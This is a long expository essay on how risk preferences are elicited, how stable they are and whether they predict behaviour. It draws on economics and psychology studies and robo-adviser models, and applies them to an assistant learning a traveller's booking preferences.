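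People priced the mirrors, which carried no risk, much like the lotteries. They overvalued sets with few winning boxes and undervalued sets with many, and this pattern was about 97% as strong in mirrors as in lotteries. Those who strayed furthest from the average value in one version also tended to do so in the other, with a correlation of 0.68. Changing how people were asked for a price affected their answers about four times as much as removing the risk did. This means the method can change people's answers even when they only have to work out an average and don't have to construct a preference.

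The blog Data Colada disputes Oprea's interpretation. Three quarters of his participants made mistakes on the comprehension questions. The typical person in the remaining quarter priced mirrors correctly but priced lotteries in the usual uneven way. About 21% of all participants valued a worse lottery above a better one, compared with about 3% in earlier experiments, so many of the answers may have been close to random. In his reply, Oprea argues that the correlation between how people price mirrors and how they price lotteries is about as strong among those who made no errors in training.

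A larger study, *When Are Decisions Improvable?* (Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues, 2026), supports the critics on the main point. It collected 74,000 decisions from more than 4,000 people. When participants understood that the riskless tasks carried no risk, the patterns became much weaker in those tasks but remained strong in the risky ones. So confusion explains much of the similarity that Oprea found, but bad arithmetic alone doesn't explain people's caution about real risks. The study doesn't settle why their answers change with the method of asking. A better test would check whether people who price the riskless tasks correctly still price lotteries differently when the method changes.

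### How to tell a constructed preference from a mistake

Asking people how sure they are is a poor way to separate the two. Bernheim and colleagues found that people often report low confidence because the gamble might turn out badly, because they like both options almost equally, or because they are unsure what they should value. Low confidence was also associated with stronger reactions to changes in the odds and payoffs of risky choices, whereas the drift towards a default would weaken them.

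Repeating the question is more useful, because random errors should change direction from one answer to the next. *How to reveal people's preferences* reports that most methods based on lists of paired choices gave substantially different results within 30 minutes, so some of the disagreement between methods is noise. But a transcript from Lichtenstein and Slovic shows a student who reversed his preference in the same direction every time. One bet gave him 35 chances in 36 of winning 400 points, and the other gave him 11 in 36 of winning 1,600. He chose the first bet all three times, yet each time bid more for the second. He always bid 400 points for the first bet, the most he could win, so he seems to have started from the prize and not adjusted for the odds. Repeating the question can't distinguish a habitual shortcut like this from a preference.

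The interviewer then asked whether he was satisfied with his bids and choices, and he said yes. How people respond when they see the conflict between their answers is better evidence. Someone who has made a mistake should recognise it and withdraw the same answer, whichever one the interviewer questions first. Someone whose preference is still forming may stand by both answers, or settle on whichever one the conversation makes easier to defend.

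Plott later proposed that people discover their preferences through experience, so their answers are unstable at first and settle with feedback. If he is right, a person should end up with the same risk tolerance whichever method they practise with. If people construct their preferences, practice with different methods may make their answers consistent around different values. Researchers did eventually eliminate preference reversals in experimental markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency, but such penalties would make people consistent under either explanation.

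In *Experimental methods*, Caferra, Morone and Pierno (2025) gave 97 students 24 practice rounds with real dice. Average risk tolerance changed little under three of the four methods of measuring it and rose slightly under the fourth. Students who made mistakes recording their results in the lists of paired choices were more likely to become cautious afterwards, but this did not happen with the simpler task of picking one lottery. Some of the caution measured with these lists may therefore come from confusion.

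People can construct an answer when asked and still base it on real experience. In *How people know their risk preference*, more than 3,000 people rated their willingness to take risks and then explained their ratings. They tended to recall voluntary actions that had real consequences, and other people who read the explanations judged their willingness to take risks similarly. Someone who bases her self-rating on the same memories each time will give much the same answer six months later, which would help to explain why R was so stable. People choosing between two unfamiliar lotteries recall fewer relevant memories, so the format of the question influences them more.

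The evidence supports a moderate version of the view. People often know roughly whether they lean toward caution or risk, and can draw on experience to say so, but they may have no exact trade-off between risk and return until a question requires one. The strong version, that people have no preferences before they are asked, fits poorly with the students who were cautious under every method.

### An assistant that helps the user decide

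If users are still forming a preference, an assistant can't find it just by asking a better question. Slovic and two colleagues advised people who design surveys about environmental values to act as "architects, working to build a defensible expression of value", rather than as archaeologists uncovering what is already there. Slovic reports a similar argument from the philosopher Douglas MacLean, that a doctor who explains treatments is helping the patient form a preference, and so should do it consciously and without dominating her. An assistant would likewise set out the real options and their consequences, and ask the user for her reasons as well as her choice.

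The assistant should ask about a trade-off in more than one way only when the answers could lead to different bookings. The traveller to Lisbon, for example, might be able to land at six for €190 or at eleven for €130. The assistant could ask which flight she prefers, which draws attention to the arrival time, and how much extra she would pay to land early, which draws attention to the money. If she chooses the €190 flight but says she would pay only €20 more to arrive early, the assistant should point out that the earlier flight costs €60 more and let her resolve the conflict, rather than average the two answers or pick one for her.

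The assistant should also treat her first answer as provisional. It can act on the answer for this trip, preferably with a fare she can cancel, without recording that she values five hours at €60. It would have better reason to adopt a lasting rule if she made similar trade-offs on later trips, when the options looked different and the question was asked in another way.

Some of what the assistant needs to know is settled before it asks. How much she would pay to arrive early may depend on the question, but her mother's dinner starts at eight however the question is worded. The assistant should therefore ask about her plans in Lisbon before it asks her to weigh time against money. Once it knows about the dinner, it can rule out the flight that lands at eleven without asking her to put a price on those five hours.

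## The view that choices reveal more than answers

If the wording of a question shapes the answer, an adviser can look instead at what clients have already done with their money. A client's decision to keep her shares through the 2008 crash is better evidence of how much risk she will tolerate than any answer about an imaginary crash. Economists call this approach revealed preference. They assume that people choose sensibly, then infer the preferences that would explain their choices.

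Klement proposed that advisers use clients' past transactions and investment diaries. CFA Institute's *Beyond the Questionnaire* (2015) describes the diary method. The client records each transaction and her reason for it as she makes it, and the entries gradually build a picture of her preferences and constraints. The same article recommends asking about relatives' financial habits, much as a doctor asks about illness in the family.

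Real choices have consequences, and people tend to accept more risk when the stakes are imaginary. Some choices are also made under stress that a questionnaire can't reproduce. And choices accumulate without taking more of the client's time, so an adviser can average out random errors in them as she would with answers.

### An adviser that learns from portfolios

*Robo-advising* (Alsabah, Capponi and colleagues, 2019) describes an automated adviser that learns a client's risk aversion from the portfolios she picks. In the model, the market moves between three states, from calm to turbulent, and the client's risk aversion may differ between them. Every month the program either asks her to divide her money between shares and a safe asset, or divides it for her.

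When she chooses, the program runs the risky-share formula backwards:

γ = μ / (w × σ²)

With the figures used earlier (an excess return of 5% and a variance of 0.0324), a client who puts 50% in shares behaves as if her risk aversion were 3.1. If she next picks 30% and then 40%, the implied values are 5.1 and 3.9. The program keeps a running average:

new estimate = old estimate + (latest value − old estimate) ÷ number of choices so far

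The system's estimate goes from 3.1 to 4.1 to 4.0. After the investor has made a preset number of choices in that market state, the system invests without further input, here putting 38% in shares. It doesn't track the uncertainty in its estimate.

The program limits its questions because answering them takes the client's time. Alsabah and colleagues assume that choosing a portfolio takes her an hour, worth about $30, or 0.08% of a typical account of $37,500. In the middle market state, the monthly variance of shares is 0.0016, and a client with a γ of 10 should hold 42% in shares. If the program gives her 49%, her loss under the value equation is ½ × 10 × 0.0016 × 0.07², or about 0.004% a month. Even a question that removed the whole error would take 20 months in that state to recover its cost. If the program instead gives her 20%, she loses about 0.04% a month, and the question would recover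 its cost in two months. The program's designers set the number of questions in advance, at five per market state in the main simulations, rather than having the program make this calculation each month.

In those simulations, the clients' risk aversion ranged from 4.4 to 16.6, and an estimate from a single choice could be off by as much as 6. The original figures are half as large because the model leaves out the ½ in the penalty for uncertainty. Within two years, the program did almost as well as one that knew each client's risk aversion from the start. It also did better than clients who chose for themselves every month, even when their time cost nothing, because it averaged out their mistakes.

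Five choices don't necessarily measure risk aversion precisely. By one of Alsabah and colleagues' worst-case formulas, the program would need about 25,000 choices in each market state to identify the exact value on their scale with 95% confidence. Five are enough in the simulations because small errors in the risky share matter little.

The results also depend on the assumption that clients' choices are right on average. Capponi, Ólafsson and Zariphopoulou (2019), in *Personalized Robo-Advising*, consider clients who report too little risk aversion after the market rises and too much after it falls. An adviser that rarely asks clients about their risk aversion has outdated information, but one that asks often picks up reactions to recent returns, which would tend to cancel out over longer periods. The best interval between questions is longer for clients who react more strongly to the market.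 Wealthfront, a large American robo-adviser, similarly let clients change their risk score only once a month. Both designs are mathematical models, and neither shows how well the method works with real investors.

### Choosing gambles that tell clients apart

Alsabah and colleagues' program is closely related to inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program receives numerical rewards and learns behaviour that earns more of them. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the rewards that would explain someone's behaviour.

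An adviser can learn faster if it also designs the choices. Suppose it wants to know whether a client's γ is 2 or 4, and it offers an investment with a volatility of 20%. In the textbook model, the penalty for uncertainty is then 4% if γ is 2 and 8% if γ is 4. An expected gain of 6% would distinguish the two, because the model predicts that only a client with a γ of 2 would accept. An expected gain of 10% wouldn't, because either client would accept.

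In *Eliciting Risk Aversion with Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Interactive Questioning*, Cheng, Coache and Jaimungal (2023) developed this idea for a wider range of attitudes to risk. Their program starts with a list of possible risk aversions and designs a choice that clients with different risk aversions would make differently. After the client chooses, the program gives less weight to the risk aversions that would make her choice a poor one, then designs the next choice. The researchers proved that even random questions would eventually identify the client's risk aversion, and in simulations the designed questions did so much faster. The proof assumes that the list contains her true risk aversion and that she always chooses what is best for her.

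Chen and Liu (2024), in *A Robo-Advisor System*, tried a related method on people. Their program selects pairs of options for the user to choose between, such as a certain ¥800 or a 0.1% chance of ¥1,000,000, and fits a curve for how much the user values different sums. With a simulated user, ten selected pairs brought the program's middle estimate closer to the true curve than twenty random pairs did. They then gave eight pairs to three people with very different incomes, and later to another 60. In the larger group, women were more cautious than men on average. People with lower incomes also appeared more cautious, but that difference fell just short of statistical significance.

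These patterns suggest that the choices weren't random. But the prizes were imaginary, and Chen and Liu didn't compare the results with how the participants invested. That comparison matters because choice tasks have generally been poor at predicting real-world behaviour.

### How a default weakens the evidence

All these programs treat a choice as a sign of what the client wants. Suppose half of an adviser's clients are cautious and half are bold. Cautious clients pick a safe fund 80% of the time, and bold clients pick it 30% of the time. Out of 100 clients of each type, 80 cautious and 30 bold clients would pick the safe fund, so if a new client picks it, the probability that she is cautious is 80 ÷ (80 + 30), or about 73%.

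Now suppose that clients get the safe fund unless they ask for something else, and that 70% of each type accept it. Of 100 cautious clients, 70 accept the default and 24 of the other 30 choose the safe fund anyway, making 94. Of 100 bold clients, 70 accept the default and 9 choose the safe fund, making 79. If the new client ends up in the safe fund, the probability that she is cautious is 94 ÷ (94 + 79), or 54%, barely above the 50% the adviser would have assumed without seeing her choice.

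The next table extends the example to five annual choices, on the assumption that the same people accept the default every year while the others make a new choice each time.

| What the client does | Probability that she is cautious if everyone chooses actively | Probability if 70% accept the safe default |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the safe fund once | 73% | 54% |
| Takes the safe fund five years running | 99% | 53% |
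| Takes the bold fund once | 22% | 22% |

After five years, a program that ignored the default would put the probability that the client was cautious near 100%, when the evidence supported a figure barely above 50%. More of the same data would only raise its estimate further. A client who rejects the default, however, must have made an active choice, so her choice provides as much information as it would have without a default.

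The main objection to relying on choices is that behaviour mixes what people want with their habits, beliefs, circumstances and mistakes. Defaults are only one source of this confusion. A client who sells during a crash may dislike risk, expect prices to fall further, or need cash for a tax bill. Another may have kept her shares because she forgot she owned them. A portfolio can reflect the adviser's preferences as well as the client's.

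### One pattern of behaviour, opposite goals

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that no amount of observation can separate these ingredients without further assumptions. They describe a person in two parts. One is a goal. The other is a "planner", which turns the goal into behaviour and includes all the person's skill, biases and errors:

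behaviour = planner(goal)

An observer sees only behaviour, and any behaviour is compatible with any goal, because a planner (the process that turns goals into behaviour) could produce that behaviour whatever the goal.

A client who always picks the safe fund may want safety and choose well, may want risk but always do the opposite of what would get it, or may have no goal and pick the safe fund automatically. All three explanations predict the same behaviour in every possible situation, so watching the client for longer can't rule any of them out.

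Choosing the simplest explanation of someone's behaviour probably wouldn't identify the most reasonable one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would produce the explanation. Turning a sensible explanation into its perverse opposite takes only a few extra instructions, which reverse both the goal and the planner. The explanation with no goal is among the shortest, since it contains little beyond a description of the behaviour. An explanation that most people would find reasonable is probably longer, because it has to specify how strongly each bias affects each decision, though Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this without proving it.

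Nobody believes that a client is perfectly perverse, but milder versions of the problem affect real advice. Suppose a client repeatedly puts 39% of her money in shares. At least two explanations fit every choice she has made. If her choices are right on average, her risk aversion (γ) is 4 and she has the portfolio she wants. If fear always makes her hold half of what she would choose on reflection, her γ is 2 and she should have 77% in shares.

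The two models of automated advisers interpret a client's choices differently, and her transactions can't show which interpretation is right. Suppose she buys more shares in a rising market. In Alsabah and colleagues' model, her risk aversion itself depends on the market, so the program should follow her choices. In Capponi and colleagues' model, some of the change in her buying is due to a bias that the adviser should discount.

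Armstrong and Mindermann don't conclude that the task is hopeless. People often agree when they judge one another's aims and mistakes, so they must share some assumptions about which choices are reasonable. An adviser needs such assumptions too. Davies makes one when he treats selling in a crash as a loss of nerve rather than evidence of low risk tolerance.

### Longer use with opposite effects

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, describe a common case in which behaviour and wishes differ. A guest at a party eats nearly a whole bowl of crisps. The host might conclude that the guest wants more, but the guest may be hoping someone will take the bowl away. Website operators face the same problem when they use the time people spend on a site to measure how much they like it.

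In their model, an impulsive part of the user and a reflective part share control. The reflective part wants to see a certain number of items, but after each item the impulsive part may carry on regardless. If q is the chance that the reflective part wants another item and p is the chance that the impulsive part carries on, the averages are:

items she wants = 1 ÷ (1 − q)

extra items she views on impulse = p ÷ (1 − p)

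Suppose each item she wants is worth 3 to her, each unwanted item is worth nothing, and every item takes time she values at 1. The website starts with q = 0.5 and p = 0, then tries two changes.

| Version of the site | Items viewed | Items she wants | Net value to her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| More worthwhile (q rises to 0.75) | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Harder to stop using (p rises to two thirds) | 4 | 2 | 2 |

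Both changes double the time she spends on the site, but one doubles its value to her and the other halves it. A company that sees only the length of her visits can't tell the two changes apart. If p keeps rising, her visits grow longer until p reaches 0.8, where they are worth nothing to her. Beyond that point she stops visiting, so the company would record her longest visits just before she left.

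The company in this model wants to please its users, not exploit them, but it still goes wrong because it assumes that whatever they do is what they want. The model is purely theoretical, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

### What a few extra questions can recover

The company could tell the cases apart by asking the user how many items she had wanted to see. She would say four after the worthwhile change and two after the other. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest collecting such answers from a small sample of users, then using them to decide how far to trust the larger record of behaviour. They also suggest introducing breaks. If a pause makes people leave much sooner, many of them were probably continuing on impulse. Another warning sign is that visits grow longer while the number of visitors falls.

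Investment diaries work in a similar way. In the example with the safe default, the probability that the client is cautious would rise back to 73% if her diary showed that she had compared the funds, but would stay at 50% if she wrote that she never looked at the alternatives. The reasons in a diary are still answers, and she may construct them as she writes. But she records them at the time of a real decision, so she has less to imagine or remember.

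An automated adviser can also combine proposals with questions. *PreFER* (Wang and Wong, October 2026) describes a design in which the client scores one proposed investment at a time, before anyone knows how it will turn out. She sees the possible gains and losses with their probabilities, and the model treats her score as the chance that she would accept. The score is highest when the proposal matches her risk aversion and falls as the proposal becomes more cautious or bolder than she would like.

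A score therefore fits two possible values of γ. Suppose the program makes a proposal suited to a γ of 5, and the investor's score would fit a γ of either 4 or 6.5. If she adds that the proposal is too cautious, only 4 remains. One round would be enough if her scores were perfectly accurate and her preferences had the assumed mathematical form. Because real scores would contain errors, the program can average the values implied by several rounds.

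Wang and Wong ran simulations in which a shock, such as an emotional upset, could disturb the client's feedback in any round. In one run, the score of a program that used only the latest feedback fell from 99.4% to 43.1% in a single round. With averaging and the same random events, the score rose from 90.6% to 97.6%.

No real clients took part, and Wang and Wong assume that errors in a client's scores average out to zero. If a client were always more fearful when scoring proposals than she would be on reflection, the program's estimate would settle on the wrong value, even as its calculated uncertainty shrank. They also assume that she judges each proposal using the program's market forecast, so if she expected a crash but didn't say so, the program would count her pessimism as risk aversion.

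The reply to Armstrong and Mindermann is therefore sound in principle. Modest assumptions and a few direct questions can make behaviour informative again. But the designs that learn risk aversion most efficiently were tested on simulated clients built to satisfy those assumptions, and it is not yet clear whether real clients come close enough. For now, advisers have good reason to use clients' choices alongside their answers, but not to treat choices as a substitute for asking.

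### Learning from a traveller's past bookings

Alsabah and colleagues suggest that their method could also help a self-driving taxi service learn from a rider's choices how much she minds an uncertain arrival time. An assistant could study the Lisbon traveller's bookings in the same way. If she took the cheapest flight on each of her last four trips, even when it landed late, the assistant might conclude that she cares more about price than about arrival times.

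If the assistant had preselected the cheapest flight each time, those four bookings would be weak evidence, like the client's five years in the safe fund. A single trip where she rejected its suggestion and paid €40 more to land before dark would be stronger evidence. The assistant could learn still more by briefly asking why she changed the booking and recording her reason with it, as in an investment diary. If she wanted to avoid driving an unfamiliar hire car at night, the assistant would have little reason to expect her to pay more to land before dark when she planned to take the metro.

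None of these bookings could reveal her mother's birthday dinner, and she may have been happy to land late on the earlier trips only because nobody was expecting her.

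## How stable measured preferences are over time

If risk tolerance is a lasting trait, people who answer the same questions years apart should give similar answers, apart from random error. If people construct their preferences as they answer, their answers should be stable only when something else keeps them so, such as drawing on the same memories. And if choices are better evidence than answers, they should be at least as stable.

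### What 358 measures have in common

The largest test is *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity* (Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which combined 33 panels, or surveys that question the same people repeatedly. The data cover 579,114 respondents and 358 measures, which were self-ratings, choice tasks, and reports of how often people do risky things such as smoking. The paper calculated 74,264 correlations between people's scores at one time and their scores up to 20 years later.

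Such a correlation can fall short of 1 because the scores contain random error or because people have changed. One pair of surveys can't separate the two, but many pairs with different gaps can. Random error lowers the correlation by as much after a month as after ten years, whereas real change builds up. The model that Bagaïni and colleagues fitted uses this difference:

correlation after t years = reliability × (1 − c × (1 − sᵗ))

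Here c is the share of the reliable differences between people that comes from things that can change, and s is how far those things persist from one year to the next. When the gap between surveys is zero, the part in brackets equals 1, so the correlation equals the reliability. The model estimates reliability by extending the curve back to that point. A bad mood that has passed by the next survey therefore counts as error here, unlike in Cronbach's alpha.

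| Kind of measure | Average reliability | Least reliable area | Most reliable area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-ratings | 0.61 | Work, 0.52 | Recreation, 0.66 |
| Reported frequency of risky acts | 0.60 | Ethics, 0.18 | Smoking, 0.91 |
| Choice tasks | 0.25 | Insurance, 0.21 | Investment, 0.33 |

Even in choice tasks about investment, two thirds of the differences between people's scores are noise. Choice tasks were less reliable than questionnaires about people's moods, even though most choice tasks combined several choices and most self-ratings were a single question. Steady behavior is not always evidence of a steady preference. The figure for smoking, for example, may reflect addiction, which can keep people smoking for decades.

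Correlations fell substantially as the gap grew. If half of the reliable differences can change (c = 0.5) and s is 0.8, then under the formula a self-rating with a reliability of 0.61 would correlate with itself at 0.55 after one year, 0.40 after five and 0.34 after ten, before levelling out just above 0.30. The actual fall was smaller for choice tasks, whose correlations were lower to begin with. Self-ratings were most stable in middle age, so a client's answers may become less stable as she approaches retirement. Unexplained differences between survey panels accounted for about 19% of the variation in the correlations, which is a reason not to rely on the stability figure from any single study.

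Bagaïni and colleagues also compared different measures taken at the same time and found an average correlation of 0.17. Self-ratings correlated most strongly with one another, at 0.41, compared with about 0.2 within each of the other two groups of measures. Correlations between groups were around 0.1 or lower.

Measurement error explains only part of the weak agreement between self-ratings and choice tasks. With reliabilities of 0.61 for self-ratings and 0.25 for choice tasks, correcting an observed correlation of 0.1 for error raises it only to about 0.26. Differences in reliability also explained less than 1% of the variation in how well pairs of measures agreed. So people partly keep their rank relative to others from year to year, but that rank depends on which measure researchers use.

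### Investors in the 2008 crisis

Panel studies mostly cover ordinary years, but an adviser also needs to know what happens to a client's risk tolerance in a crash. Two surveys of investors around 2008 seem to have produced opposite results on this question.

Weber, Weber and Nosić (2013), in *Who takes Risks When and Why*, surveyed customers of Barclays' online brokerage in Britain. Davies was among the Barclays staff who helped design the survey. Most of the first-round answers came just before Lehman Brothers collapsed in September 2008, and three more rounds followed at three-month intervals. In each round, customers divided an imaginary £100,000 between British shares and a safe investment paying 4%. They also rated, from 1 to 7, how strongly they agreed that they were likely to put a significant sum into a high-risk investment, and how risky they thought the market was.

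| Average answer | Sept 2008 | Dec 2008 | March 2009 | June 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the £100,000 put into shares | 56.0% | 52.8% | 46.5% | 53.5% |
| Willingness to make a high-risk investment | 3.34 | 3.63 | 3.55 | 3.55 |
| Perceived risk of the market | 4.76 | 5.17 | 5.15 | 4.52 |

The customers took less risk and then more, while their stated willingness to take risk hardly changed. Changes in how they rated the market's likely risk and return helped explain the changes in their allocations, but changes in willingness did not. Their ratings of the market's risk correlated at only 0.18 to 0.30 with the volatility implied by their best- and worst-case forecasts, so an adviser who asks only for percentage forecasts may miss the perception that drives the decision. Weber and colleagues conclude that advisers should ask about expectations often and correct mistaken ones, but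 needn't keep measuring attitudes to risk.

That advice is based on the average rating, which stayed steady. Among the 89 customers who answered all four times, only about 56% kept their willingness rating within one point. But the rest may not have changed their minds. If ratings have a standard deviation of 1.7 points (an assumed figure) and a reliability of 0.61, the typical error is about 1.1 points. Four ratings from a customer whose willingness never changed would then differ by about two points from lowest to highest. Because the survey asked only one question per round, it can't show which customers really changed.

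Measured risk aversion rose, however, among clients of an Italian bank between 2007 and 2009. Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales (2017), in *Time Varying Risk Aversion*, used the bank's client survey from the summer of 2007 and had 666 of the same people questioned again in June 2009. The share who wanted a low return with no risk rose from 16% to 43%. The clients also considered a hypothetical choice between a certain sum and opening one of two doors, one hiding €10,000 and the other nothing. On average, they valued the gamble at about €4,030 in 2007 and €2,790 in 2009.

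Gloomier forecasts for the stock market can't explain the second result, because the odds behind the doors were always even. Losses can't explain it either, because the value placed on the gamble fell just as far among the 295 clients who had lost nothing on their investments at the bank. Pensioners and public employees, whose incomes were safe, became no less cautious than everyone else. Guiso and colleagues suspect that fear was the cause. In a separate experiment, students who had watched five minutes of a horror film demanded a risk premium 27% higher than other students did, and the effect was confined to those who disliked horror films. The experiment shows that fear can shift the measure, but not that it did so among the bank's clients.

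Some clients seem to have acted on their new caution. After Lehman collapsed, clients whose answer about risk and return had become more cautious sold a net 5.2% of their risky assets a month, compared with 2.1% for the others. Before the collapse, the two groups had sold at almost the same rate. The gap after the collapse is only weakly significant, and the doors question did not reliably distinguish sellers from non-sellers. Changes in the two answers had a correlation of just 0.12, so an adviser would often have flagged different clients depending on which answer they used.

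Both surveys can be right, because they began at different times. Guiso and colleagues point out that they collected their first answers long before the crisis, whereas the British survey began in September 2008, when markets were already in trouble. British shares had fallen by about 12% in the previous three months. If the British customers had already become less willing to take risk by then, their answers would have been low and steady throughout the survey. The answers from June 2009 fit this account. The British allocation to shares was almost back to its September level, while the Italians were still far more cautious than in 2007.

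The questions differed too. Guiso and colleagues acknowledge that a client's preferred mix of risk and return depends partly on what she thinks the market offers. This makes their first question more like the British allocation task, where answers also changed, than the British attitude question, where they didn't. The investors differed as well, since the British customers were 93% men and had chosen to trade online. Nobody asked both groups the same questions from the same date, so the timing explanation is plausible but untested.

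### Daily movement during COVID-19

Many more studies followed during the pandemic, and their results conflict. Bokern, Linde and colleagues (2023), in *The Robustness of Preferences during a Crisis*, tested 1,035 Dutch adults in four waves between February 2020 and April 2021 and found no robust change in average risk tolerance. They also reviewed other experiments with real payments. People became more cautious in some, less cautious in some, and did not change in several.

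Findings conflict partly because they depend on the measure used. In *Stability of Risk Preferences During COVID-19*, Zhang and Palma (2022) tested 322 Americans on four measures, some in February 2020 and the rest in three rounds after the national emergency began in March. In one task, participants earned a cent for each pump of a virtual balloon but lost the money if it burst. Men tested during the emergency made about 11 fewer pumps than men tested before it, while women's results barely differed. A task in which participants chose among six gambles showed no significant change for either sex.

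The clearest changes on the two questionnaires were among women, who scored lower on social risks and on seeking new experiences. The drop in social risk came mainly from two questions about careers, one of them about starting again in one's mid-thirties. A woman could reasonably answer that question more cautiously during mass layoffs without having become more cautious in general. Scores for financial risk did not change significantly. A researcher who used only one of these measures could have reported a change in men, in women or in neither, depending on the measure.

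Averages over weeks may also hide shorter-term changes. *Time-varying risk and time preferences* (Goossens and Knoef, 2025) analysed 2,266 responses from a Dutch survey that ran daily for most of March and December 2020, with different people answering on different days. In March, 2,020 people took part, and 246 of them answered again in December. Each made 20 decisions about dividing €10,000 between an earlier payment and a later, sometimes uncertain one, and the researchers used these decisions to calculate risk aversion (γ).

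The median γ was 1.69 in both months. Within those months, γ was higher on days when hospital admissions for COVID-19 were growing faster. A rise of 73 percentage points (two standard deviations) in the daily growth rate was associated with an increase in γ from 1.69 to 1.77. In the risky-share formula, with the same market figures as before, that increase would lower the share from 91% to 87%. By comparison, switching from one choice task to another more than halved the recommended share in Holzmeister and Stefan's experiment.

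Even this small change is uncertain. Everyone who answered on the same day has the same hospital figure, so the survey effectively compares about 50 days rather than 2,266 independent cases. The main calculation doesn't account for this. Across the 30 days of March, the correlation between γ and the growth in admissions was 0.35, just short of conventional statistical significance. Among people who answered twice, the estimated effect was similar in size but too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

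Goossens and Knoef also used a self-rating and a simple choice among six gambles, and neither changed with admissions. They think these measures are too coarse to register daily changes, but the changes may also be specific to the more complicated task. *Preferences, Disposition Effect and COVID-19*, an earlier paper by the same researchers, reported that risk seeking increased in a Dutch panel as the crisis emerged. A trend over weeks could differ from a daily response, but together the two results make it hard to say whether the pandemic made people more or less willing to take risks.

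### Keeping a rank and keeping a level

The panels measure whether people keep their rank relative to others, while the pandemic studies mostly measure whether the average level stays the same. Neither shows whether a particular client still wants her current portfolio.

Ada, Ben and Cora are three invented clients whose risk aversion (γ) is 2, 4 and 8. The table shows the risky share that suits each of them now and after two possible changes.

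| Client | Risky share now | If everyone's γ doubles | If Ada and Cora trade places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 77% | 39% | 19% |
| Ben | 39% | 19% | 39% |
| Cora | 19% | 10% | 77% |

If everyone's γ doubles, the correlation between the old and new values is 1, because multiplying all the values by the same number doesn't affect a correlation. A panel study would report complete stability, yet all three clients would be holding twice as much in shares as they should. If Ada and Cora swap values of γ, the average stays the same, so a study like that of Bokern and colleagues, in which nobody took part twice, would also report complete stability. Ada would then have four times as much in shares as she should, and Cora a quarter as much.

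To tell whether a client's risk tolerance has changed, an adviser has to compare her new score with her old one. Both scores contain error, so the difference between them contains more. On a scale with a standard deviation of 10 points and a reliability of 0.61, the typical error is 6.2 points in one score and 6.2 × √2, or 8.8 points, in the difference between two. Her score would have to move by about 17 points before the adviser could be 95% confident that her risk tolerance had changed. With a longer questionnaire and a reliability of 0.80, it would still have to move by 12. An annual retest with a short form will therefore miss most real changes, and an adviser who reacts to every movement will mostly be responding to measurement error.

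### How long to trust a stored profile

Risk preferences are partly stable, as the stable-trait view holds, but the most stable part is how a person ranks against others on self-ratings. Different measures agree only weakly, which is a serious problem for the idea of a single trait, and the Italian survey suggests that a whole population's risk tolerance can shift within two years.

Answers about unfamiliar lotteries are the least stable, as we would expect if people form their preferences while being questioned. Carelessness would have the same effect, so the finding supports this view without confirming it. The results give mixed support to the view that choices are more trustworthy than answers. Staged choices are the least stable evidence, while reports of real behaviour are as stable as self-ratings on average, though habit and circumstance may explain much of that stability.

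These studies support trusting an old answer less as it ages, though none gives a date on which a profile expires. Suppose a user's self-rating is 10 points above average. With a reliability of 0.61, the best estimate of her true position that day is about 6 points above average, because some of the 10 is probably random error. Under the rates of change assumed earlier, the best estimate five years later is 4 points above average. Using the five-year correlation of about 0.5 that Mata and colleagues found for self-ratings, it would be 5 points. An AI assistant could therefore keep using a rating that is several years old, but should give it less weight and revise it more readily when new evidence arrives.

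The assistant should check beliefs much more often. In the British survey, respondents' perception of the market's risk rose and fell within nine months, while their average willingness to take risks remained stable. If the traveller to Lisbon used to accept short connections but refuses one during a month of airport strikes, the assistant should ask how likely she thinks a delay is before recording that she has become more cautious.

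A large shock is a reason to ask about risk tolerance again, however recent the profile is. Davies would advise waiting for the fear to pass. But the Italian clients were still unusually cautious nine months after Lehman collapsed, so waiting could mean disregarding a client's stated wishes for many months.

A company with many users could detect a general shift without questioning all of them. If it asked a new random sample of 400 users the same question each month, and the standard deviation was still 10 points, it could distinguish a change of about 1.4 points in the average from noise, compared with 17 points for one person. When the average moved, the assistant could ask everyone again. This check would miss users who had traded places like Ada and Cora, so the assistant would still have to ask each user again from time to time, even when the average was steady.

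## Whether answers predict real behaviour

The stability studies show that people's self-ratings are partly stable over time. An adviser also needs to know whether the stable part predicts what people do with their money. In 2018, Mata and colleagues noted that psychologists had shown intelligence predicts success at school and work, but had done little to test whether risk tolerance predicts later outcomes. The existing tests seem to contradict one another.

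### Dutch answers and official records

The most direct test comes from *The Convergent and External Validity of Risk Preference Elicitation Methods* (Bokern, Linde and colleagues, 2023), a discussion paper published by the Dutch pensions research network Netspar. The team invited 18,000 employees and 18,000 self-employed people by letter, and 4,282 completed two online surveys in May and June 2020. Statistics Netherlands then matched their answers to official records.

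Participants did four choice tasks. In one, they repeatedly divided €75 between a guaranteed payment in eight weeks and a later payment that sometimes had a 50%, 70% or 90% chance of arriving. Each of the other three was a list of ten choices between two gambles, or between a gamble and a sure sum. One participant in five received real money for one decision, €77 on average. Participants also rated their willingness to take risks from 0 to 10, in general and with their money, career and health.

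The records covered five kinds of field behaviour: how much the household had saved, whether it owned shares or bonds, what fraction of its financial assets these made up, whether it had debts other than a mortgage or student loan, and whether the participant was self-employed. Participants themselves reported on two more, social distancing and hand washing during the first COVID-19 lockdown.

Each self-rating had a statistically significant link with at least six of the seven behaviours, and each choice task with at most three. Among just the five recorded behaviours, the self-ratings had significant links in 18 of 20 tests and the choice tasks in 2 of 20, where chance would produce about one. The table shows how three of the recorded behaviours differ between people who are one standard deviation apart on a measure but alike in age, sex, family situation, income and other wealth.

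| Measure | Chance of owning investments | Chance of being self-employed | Savings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rating, money | +11 points | +9 points | −11% |
| Self-rating, general | +5 points | +8 points | −20% |
| Self-rating, career | +2 points (not significant) | +12 points | −18% |
| Self-rating, health | +1 point (not significant) | +6 points | −12% |
| Four choice tasks | +1 to +2 points (none significant) | +1 to +2 points (one significant) | −4% to +2% (none significant) |

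About 30% of the households owned investments, so 11 points is a large difference.

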